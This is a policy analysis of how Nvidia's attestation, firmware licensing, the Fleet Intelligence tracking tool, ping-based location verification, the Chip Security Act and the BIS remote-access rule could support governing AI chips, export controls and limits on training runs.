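Signed firmware prevents the chip from running unauthorised code, but it gives outsiders no way to check what the chip is running. Attestation provides a signed report of what is running, which another computer can verify. Nvidia's attestation process has five steps.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on the GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
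2. Whenever the GPU starts, it hashes the firmware that it loads, a process known as measured boot. It combines these measurements with its fused secret to derive a second key for signing reports.
3. A verifier, usually software that the customer runs, collects a chain of five certificates that links the report-signing key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
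4. The verifier sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report with that number and 64 measurement records, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. The verifier downloads the reference values that Nvidia has signed for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means failure.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of an attestation result, including the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match. The result doesn't identify the user or the model. But if the firmware included a check that a regulator wanted, attestation could prove that a particular chip was running it.

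Nvidia certifies the chips, revokes certificates and decides which firmware counts as genuine. Customers can check a report themselves or send it to Nvidia's online service, according to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*. Intel also runs a verifier, but Nvidia's service still compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values. Under its privacy notice, Nvidia collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity when it runs these checks. It gets this information only about GPUs whose users ask for attestation.

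The same method works for other parts of a cluster. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network cards and the switches that connect GPUs. That would matter for a rule on large training runs, which depend on those connections.

### How Nvidia already uses its control

Attestation's main commercial use is confidential computing, which protects a customer's work from the company that owns the machine. The hardware encrypts data moving between CPU and GPU, and between GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases session keys only after attestation succeeds. Nvidia's hardware can therefore already make a function depend on proof of which software is running.

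In confidential mode, an H100 can also shut out the machine's own administrator. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million positions in a block of the chip's control registers from the host computer. About 8% returned data in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did in confidential mode.

Confidential computing is currently a poor tool for regulators because the customer chooses whether to turn it on, runs the verifier and decides what to do with the result. It also hides model weights and prompts from the cloud company, though the company can still see rental records and power use.

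Nvidia's licences for virtual GPUs are much closer to a regulator's permit. Companies use virtual GPUs to give employees remote desktops that run on shared GPUs. Each virtual machine has to obtain a licence from a server over the network. If it can't, programs that use CUDA slow down after 20 minutes and CUDA stops working after 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*.

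This shows that Nvidia can run a permit system that cuts off CUDA. But the system works through driver software and mostly serves desktops and graphics workstations, whose owners have little reason to try to bypass it. For some other uses of the same product, Nvidia has no technical check and relies on the contract.

Nvidia also relies on a contract, the driver licence, to restrict the use of GeForce, its line of gaming cards. The current terms do not license GeForce software "for datacenter deployment". An earlier version made an exception for blockchain processing. The card works the same in a data centre as in a home computer, so the clause constrains cloud companies far more than smugglers, even though any breach automatically ends the licence.

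### Offline licensing

Researchers have proposed moving the permit from the driver into the chip. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a signed, unexpired permit. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can download the permit on another machine and copy it over.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. The owner sends the regulator a list of chip identity numbers. For each approved chip, the regulator signs a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The firmware accepts the file if the signature is valid, the chip number matches, and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the allowance and stops the chip at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just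 under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

The design can only turn a chip on or off. It can't distinguish training from inference, so the regulator would have to use other criteria to decide who gets a permit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using permits for chips exported to countries with a high risk of theft or smuggling, and allows for slowing a chip down instead of stopping it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues include permits in their plan for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), but they concede that some of their hardware measures aren't ready to use.

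Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. In the best case, a firmware update could add licensing within a year to both new chips and those already sold. Petrie based this on the H100's published security features, which include signed firmware and rollback protection, but had no access to the chip's internal design. An on/off switch should be easier to build than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia shipped in 2021, which had to detect a particular kind of workload.

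*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that firmware could add licensing, attestation and location limits without a new chip design. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature. These views are compatible, because adding controls to existing firmware is much easier than building new hardware that can withstand attacks by a determined government.

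### Objections to firmware licensing

The biggest practical difficulty with chips already in use is that someone has to install the update, and an owner who plans to break the rules won't. Petrie suggests making the update a legal duty or a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Those measures would work on a cloud company but not on a buyer of smuggled chips. Rollback protection would help only after the first installation. It is also unclear how much of the chip's code it covers, since the H100 description Petrie cites refers to firmware stored on the card, while the GSP's firmware comes with the driver.

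Firmware also depends on whatever physical protection the chip already has. Petrie accepts that someone with the right equipment might defeat the check on one chip, but doubts that they could do so reliably on thousands. If a skilled technician needed one working day per chip, freeing a 10,000-chip cluster would take about 40 years of labour. A flaw exploitable through software alone would be far more serious, because the same attack would work on every chip with almost no extra effort. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* presents firmware measures as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as a replacement for export controls.

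Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited permits. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group. But this wouldn't protect Nvidia's signing key, and anyone holding that key could sign firmware that omits the licence check. Everyone relying on the system would have to trust Nvidia to guard its key and to resist pressure from its own government.

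A chip can record used licences most securely by blowing fuses that it can never restore, but this limits how quickly a regulator could stop the chip. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If a chip had 100 fuses, used one per licence and had a five-year life, each licence would have to last at least 18 days. A regulator who refused to renew a licence might therefore wait more than two weeks for the chip to stop, and longer if the owner had saved spare licences. A chip that requested fresh authorisation each time would avoid this limit, but the system would be more complicated.

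Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against building an off switch into GPUs, on the grounds that it would create a single point of failure and help hackers. As a precedent, it cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government back door that the US introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found basic flaws in it. Nvidia also points out that its GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the post appeared after Chinese regulators had summoned the company over its H20 chips.

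A good argument against licensing is that it would create a single point of failure. If the licensing authority lost its key or stopped working, every chip that depended on it would shut down as its permit ran out. But licensing could be limited to data-centre chips, and the owner would know about it, unlike a secret back door. Nvidia's firmware key is already a single point of failure, since malicious firmware with a valid signature could disable a GPU. Licensing would add a second one and give attackers more reason to target the firmware key.

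### Guarantees that don't depend on Nvidia

Some researchers want to put the check in separate hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, which includes a "guarantee processor" that monitors what the AI chip does and tests it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the processor and the chip reveals tampering or, in a stricter version, permanently disables the chip in response.

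In the most robust design, the guarantee processor sits between the chip and the network, so all data going to or from other machines passes through it. Its designers therefore don't have to trust the inside of Nvidia's chip. They would publish the design for inspection, and the processor would accept new rules only if enough parties to an agreement approved them. That could suit two rival states, neither of which would accept an American company's secret firmware as the means of enforcing their agreement.

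The drawback is that adding the parts to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. Older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers began today, the older chips would lose their importance between mid-2030 and late 2034. A version that fits existing servers, for example by replacing the network card, could arrive sooner but would be easier to separate from the chip. Ansari adds that one processor handling all of a chip's traffic is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

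FlexHEG would also weaken the case for Nvidia as the chokepoint. The same guarantee processor could work with a TPU or an AMD chip, and whoever approved its rules would have control.

### What would remain if CUDA were open

If Nvidia published all of CUDA's source code, its chips would still accept only firmware that Nvidia had signed. The fused keys, certificates and reference values would not change, so a regulator working through Nvidia could do the same things to the chips as before.

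When Nvidia published its kernel-level driver in 2022, it gave up exclusive control of that layer but not of the chip, because the signed firmware stayed closed. This was only a partial test of opening up its software, since the driver runs only on Nvidia's own GPUs and the company did not release the libraries that competitors would most like to have.

If CUDA stayed closed but a dozen companies made chips that ran it, each company would hold the signing keys for its own firmware. Nvidia could add a check to CUDA, but it couldn't stop an old copy without the check from running on another company's chip, or verify what that chip was doing.

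The best argument that CUDA itself could be used to enforce a rule starts with the speed Nvidia's libraries add. If Nvidia withheld cuBLAS and the replacements ran at half the speed, a developer might need nearly twice as many chips to finish a job on time. Nvidia could also add a check to its libraries within weeks, without needing spare fuses, and the check could use far better information about the job than firmware has. Nvidia can also attach new legal terms to an update, as it did with the ban on translating CUDA's output.

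This argument is strong for a government that wants information from large, law-abiding companies. These companies want the newest libraries and have contracts to protect, so a regulator might learn more from a check in cuBLAS or the driver than from anything in firmware. The argument is much weaker for enforcement. Old copies of the software keep working, AI agents are making replacements easier to write, and a developer prepared to break the law would accept the loss of speed.

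CUDA's updates matter more for the firmware that comes with them than for the changes to CUDA itself. The driver's user-level and kernel-level parts must be the same version, according to Nvidia's driver manual, and the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) comes in the same package. An owner who wants the latest CUDA features therefore usually has to accept new firmware too, along with any check Nvidia has put in it. An open CUDA would weaken this pressure, because outsiders could add new features to old drivers.

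The pressure to update already varies between customers. A company that runs the same few models on the same chips for years can easily decline updates, but a frontier developer that keeps changing its software will find that harder. Buyers of a new generation of chips cannot avoid a check that was in the firmware from the start, because they have no earlier version to go back to.

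## Tracking where the chips are and who rents them

The clearest working example of a check at Nvidia helps enforce US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but officials often lose track of a chip once it leaves the factory. Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use software that shows where their chips are. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 deals with such rentals.

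### How restricted chips reach China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers extrapolate from these to undetected ones. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that the estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling remains undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is undetected, and ten times the known amount if 90% is.

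Smuggling is easy partly because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the final user, and any of them can divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced other chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

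Trade statistics give a rough idea of the scale of one route. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per chip in the Russian case, about $37,500, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 85,000 chips. But two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they classify goods or record their origin.

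US authorities have sometimes tracked shipments without Nvidia's technology. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, which reprints a Reuters report, describes officials hiding trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. Such trackers can help build a case against a particular smuggler, but only if someone suspects the shipment before it leaves.

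### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service that Nvidia announced in December 2025. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each server and reads the GPUs' telemetry. This is data the GPUs report about themselves, including power draw, utilisation, temperature and errors. The agent sends the readings to a website that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can see its machines grouped by site. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) says the tool is open source, so customers can check what it sends.

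Owners can presumably also edit the agent, so the tool needs a better way to identify a chip than the agent's own report. It uses attestation, which relies on the secret key fused into each GPU. An owner might alter the agent to misreport how busy a GPU is, but couldn't make one GPU sign as another.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software estimates a GPU's location from the time messages take to travel between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the estimate would be about as precise as those of other internet-based services. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in but not which building. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate a chip's country but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

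Fleet Intelligence was optional for everyone until November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds must use it. The customers' records will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The customer, Nvidia as the service's host, and BIS during an audit may therefore each see some of the data. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

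Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia made the announcement the day before Congress was due to question its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. It made the change under political pressure, but before any law required it, and the change needed no new technology.

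### How many chips Fleet Intelligence covers

Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs when it was announced. Nvidia had sold roughly 12 to 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, based on its share of Epoch AI's industry total. Even if all 100,000 GPUs were recent models worth 2.5 H100s each, they would equal only 250,000 H100e, or about 2% of that base. The share was probably below 1% by the end of November 2026, because Nvidia sold many more chips during the year. By these estimates, smugglers moved about four times as many chips into China in two years as Fleet Intelligence monitors worldwide.

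The new requirement will raise that number, but by a rough estimate it will reach less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Owners other than the hyperscalers hold 29% of that power, and excluding Chinese owners and SpaceXAI leaves about 20%. That share still includes American neoclouds and many companies that don't rent out chips. The requirement also leaves out the universities and resellers that C4ADS identified as smuggling routes.

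A smuggler with a stolen GPU has no reason to install the agent, but if legitimate owners install it, Nvidia and BIS can notice which chips don't report. If a neocloud in Malaysia bought 8,000 GPUs and only 5,000 report, they can ask where the other 3,000 are. This works only if somebody has a reliable list of what the neocloud bought, including chips that arrived through other companies.

Richard Rudometkin is an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia. He told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs. But a neocloud that expected no more GPUs from Nvidia would have much less reason to comply.

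### What a delay can prove

Nothing can carry a message faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply sets a limit on how far away it can be. Suppose a server at a known place sends a message to a chip and gets the answer after a time t. If signals travel at a speed v, the message and the reply together can have covered a distance of at most v × t. The distance d to the chip is therefore at most half of that:

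d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, because even the island of Hainan, off China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, since microwave links and some new kinds of fibre are faster than ordinary glass. The limit would then be 1,500 km, which still rules out Hainan.

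The real distance is usually much less than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and every piece of equipment on the way adds a delay. For example, if a chip is 300 km from the server, on a cable route of 450 km with 1 millisecond of equipment delay, the reply would take 2 × 450 / 200 + 1 = 5.5 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 550 km. A circle of that radius is larger than France and Germany combined. Using several servers in different places narrows the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles, but the overlap may still contain hundreds of data centres.

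The method is least useful near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there could rule China out only if the reply came back within 1.5 milliseconds. With a slower reply, the circle would cross the border.

A chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer than it is. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is not in China, but a slow one proves very little, because network congestion could also cause the delay. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended a tool of this kind to let owners prove that their chips are outside China.

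The GPU also has to sign each reply with its secret key, as it does in attestation. Otherwise, a smuggler could move the GPU to Shenzhen and leave a laptop near the server in Singapore to reply in its place. The laptop could forward each message to Shenzhen for the GPU to sign, but the extra distance would cause a detectable delay. Someone who extracted the key from the GPU could put it on the laptop and defeat the system, so its security depends on the same physical protection as firmware licensing.

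Signing takes time too, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit. If a type of chip never signs in less than 5 milliseconds, a verifier can subtract that time from every reply. A smuggler who found a way to sign faster could use the time saved to hide some of the real distance.

Satellite positioning would be far more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring machines keep confirming that they can reach each other. A thief would then have to move the whole group together to avoid detection. These checks can't show where the group is.

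### What tracking would cost and miss

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that delay-based tracking was feasible in the near future with software alone. Brass and Aarne estimated that setting it up and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million, or about the price of 40 H100s.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". They compared five kinds of method: on-site inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged each by whether outsiders can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating, and whether an inspector can repeat it. Only on-site inspections and delay-based geolocation, which they call ping-based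 location verification, passed all four tests. GPS and guesses based on a chip's network connections failed, mainly on security.

To compare the two methods, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. An inspector has to travel to each site, while a server can check another thousand chips at almost no extra cost. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results, because a ping can't show whether a chip that doesn't respond is in China or in storage.

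Silent chips are the main practical problem. A chip might stop replying because a smuggler has disconnected it, because it has broken down, or because its owner keeps it off the internet for security. If BIS tracked a million chips and 1% of them went silent for innocent reasons each year, investigators would have 10,000 false leads to check. The estimate of less than $1 million for the tracking software doesn't include the cost of that work.

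CSET concludes that tracking would help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so BIS can see what works before mandating anything. It also wants a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands several times. Otherwise, every reseller could claim that the next owner was supposed to report.

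Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet all of these recommendations. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but Nvidia runs the service itself and profits from the sales it is checking. Nvidia would lose a customer by reporting a smuggler, although ignoring one could hurt it far more through penalties and political trouble. The service also resembles the inventory software that CSET considered insecure, since the customer installs and operates the agent. Its cryptographic checks make it stronger than an ordinary inventory list, but they can verify only the GPUs the customer connects.

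### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making tracking compulsory. Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits also count. The Commerce Department would choose which methods to accept, so the act would not necessarily lead to location pings. The committee also gave the department more time.

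| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Companies must report chips that they can't account for | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

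If the March version became law in December 2026, chips might not need any mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until December 2030. The department could act sooner, and Rehman urges it to. Rehman also criticises the word "periodic", because owners who know when an inspector is coming can prepare, for example by borrowing a thousand GPUs for the day to replace a thousand they had sold.

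The committee's reporting clause is stronger than its choice of mechanisms. Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. A chip that stopped reporting would give BIS a reason to investigate, so smugglers could not avoid attention just by unplugging it.

Even so, the act would cover only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, which leaves out the large share of AI computing power inside the United States. Chips already in China would also remain untracked. A separate clause would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman would make this compulsory because the records could later help verify an international treaty on AI.

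The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answers the objection that the act would put an off switch in every chip by quoting a clause that bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund describes this as an explicit ban on such features, but the quoted wording only limits what the government can demand under the act. It doesn't prevent Nvidia from building an off switch, or Congress from requiring one in another law.

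The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version on July 22, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Senators considered adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act and one that would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed to attach all three.

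None of this was law in the first week of December. In remarks his office issued on December 6, Senator Jim Banks said the defence bill contained export-control legislation by Cotton and others, and urged the Senate to pass it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The final text, including its deadlines, may differ from the March version.

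### The dispute over whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered questions about the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

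Foster wants the act to pass and is recalling a private conversation, so this account alone would be weak evidence. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes it much more credible, because a company that thought tracking was infeasible would be unlikely to require its customers to use a tool for it. Transformer also reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data.

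But the association may be right that the mandates are untested. Fleet Intelligence runs on at most a few percent of Nvidia's chips, for customers who cooperate. Nobody has shown that such a system would keep working for years against smugglers with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack the security features of Nvidia's. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further and argues that the act doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. CSET's proposal for a trial period seems the best answer to these doubts, and the trial could take place during the year that the March version allows.

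Congressman Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go beyond tracking and require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the firmware licensing that Petrie and others have proposed, and would face the same objections about a single point of failure.

### Renting chips from abroad

A company that cannot import a chip can often rent one. The chip then stays at the location listed in its export papers, so even a perfect tracking system would find nothing wrong. Fleet Intelligence can show that a GPU in Malaysia is in use, but power and temperature readings don't identify who is renting it.

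The US Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Its main part requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that rent out significant amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from those countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show on shopping sites and social media.

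"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, which have about the same arithmetic speed as H100s, was 2.7 times as large as the rule now allows without a licence.

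The threshold is low enough to block frontier training. At 30% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about seven years to complete 10²⁶ operations. Data centres count together if they are linked, which means they share work and data as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres. Those chips would be almost useless for training one large model but would work well for inference, because different machines can answer different users without communicating.

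The rule also leaves room for non-Chinese companies to run Chinese models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services abroad are helping those models spread. Anyone can download an open-weight model from DeepSeek. If a Thai company with no Chinese owner rents GPUs to run it, the licence requirement for remote access would not seem to apply, because it depends on where the customer is headquartered.

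Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion especially likely. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. This favours American hyperscalers over local neoclouds. Rudometkin complained to Martin that honest customers in Malaysia now face a new layer of checks.

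US export law applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so the remote-access control regulates those transactions and affects rentals only indirectly. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chip will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. A later change of use can also trigger the requirement. Chips that never leave the United States seem to be outside this control, even if a Chinese company rents them.

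For data centres that already had such customers, the rule relies on their need for future supplies. These data centres have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nvidia has the same kind of leverage over neoclouds, though the government can cut a company off from every American supplier at once.

The legal basis is less secure than the rule's wording suggests. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, considers some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable. Nvidia supports the rule and is applying it worldwide, but wants Congress to authorise it explicitly by law. The rule's origin was also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. *US curbs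 China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

Nvidia can help enforce the rule mainly by asking its customers about their own customers, and it has to rely on their answers. A neocloud might rent 1,000 GPUs to a reseller that rents them to a company with hidden Chinese owners, much as smugglers pass chips through several intermediaries.

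### Whether any of this depends on CUDA

If Nvidia published CUDA's source code, its ability to track chips would barely change. It would still know the first buyer of each chip and could still refuse to supply a neocloud that didn't use Fleet Intelligence. A signed reply used to check a chip's location would take just as long to travel from Malaysia to Singapore. Fleet Intelligence's agent doesn't need CUDA to read a GPU's temperature or power draw, because the driver provides those readings.

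If CUDA stayed closed but a dozen companies made chips for it, Nvidia would know little about where the other companies' chips were. Nvidia could add a location check to its CUDA libraries, but it could trust the replies only if the chip makers let it verify their keys.

CUDA indirectly adds to Nvidia's bargaining power over neoclouds. A neocloud's tenants often bring code written for Nvidia's chips, so a neocloud that bought from AMD to avoid Fleet Intelligence could lose some of those tenants. This effect is probably strongest for neoclouds that rent to many small customers, who are the least able to port their code. It is weaker for a neocloud that rents most of its machines to a single large AI developer.

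Nvidia hardly needs this advantage with an honest neocloud, though, because installing a free program is a very small burden. A neocloud that earns much of its income from Chinese customers or resells chips to smugglers has much more to lose from Nvidia's checks, and might switch to AMD to escape them even if that caused a good deal of trouble with its tenants' software. Switching wouldn't exempt it from the Commerce Department's rule, which applies to advanced American chips whatever software they run.

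## Verifying what the chips are used for

The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be, but no law of physics restricts it to one kind of work, and its owner can change the software at any time. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that beneficial and harmful models need the same hardware to train and differ at most in their code and data.

A regulator might want to know how much computing a developer did, what kind of work it was (training a model, serving one to users, or something unrelated to AI), or whether a training run took place as declared. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, the regulator mostly needs to know the amount and kind of work. A rule about training data or safety tests also requires proof that the developer's account of the run is true.

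### Counting operations

Metering means counting the operations that chips perform. The number of GPUs a run needs is

GPUs = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × time)

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but during training it often waits for data or other chips. If it achieves 40% of that rate, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days.

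A regulator that knows only the number of chips and how long they ran can calculate the maximum computation they could have done. At full speed, 13,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a cautious regulator would have to question anyone who used that many for that long. At 40% utilisation, they would complete only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A meter would remove the uncertainty about utilisation.

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter for a chip. The cheapest is to adapt counters already in the H100, which track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers built these for debugging, so they offer little protection against an owner who cheats. The second, proposed by Petrie, is to spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would count down an allowance and disable essential circuits when the allowance ran out. Together they would take up less than 1% of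 an H100's transistors. The third is a separate guarantee processor, as in FlexHEG. Ansari says metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

For now, regulators rely on what developers report. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ansari found that the EU had no independent technical way to check their figures.

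Measuring a run requires knowing which chips worked together as well as how much each one computed. Each of the 32,500 H100s does about 0.003% of the work, and even a perfect meter on it wouldn't identify the run that work belongs to. That information has to come from the owner's records or from the network that connects the chips.

### Splitting a run between Nvidia chips and TPUs

Suppose a developer does half of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on Nvidia's chips and half on Google's TPUs. A perfect check at Nvidia would record 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the threshold, and report nothing. The developer could train on 16,250 H100s for 90 days, save the model, and finish the run on TPUs. It wouldn't need to make the two kinds of chip work together, which would be slow and difficult. Anthropic already has software for both.

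Nvidia could lower its own threshold to 5 × 10²⁵, but it would then flag many lawful runs. A developer could also respond by moving 60% of the work to TPUs. To catch a run split this way, the regulator needs a total across all vendors, which Nvidia cannot calculate from its own data.

### Telling training from other work

Training leaves physical traces. Inference needs only forward passes through the model. Training also runs a backward pass for each piece of text, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, and then updates the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The update depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the GPU's power draw dips. In a large cluster, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results roughly once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them.

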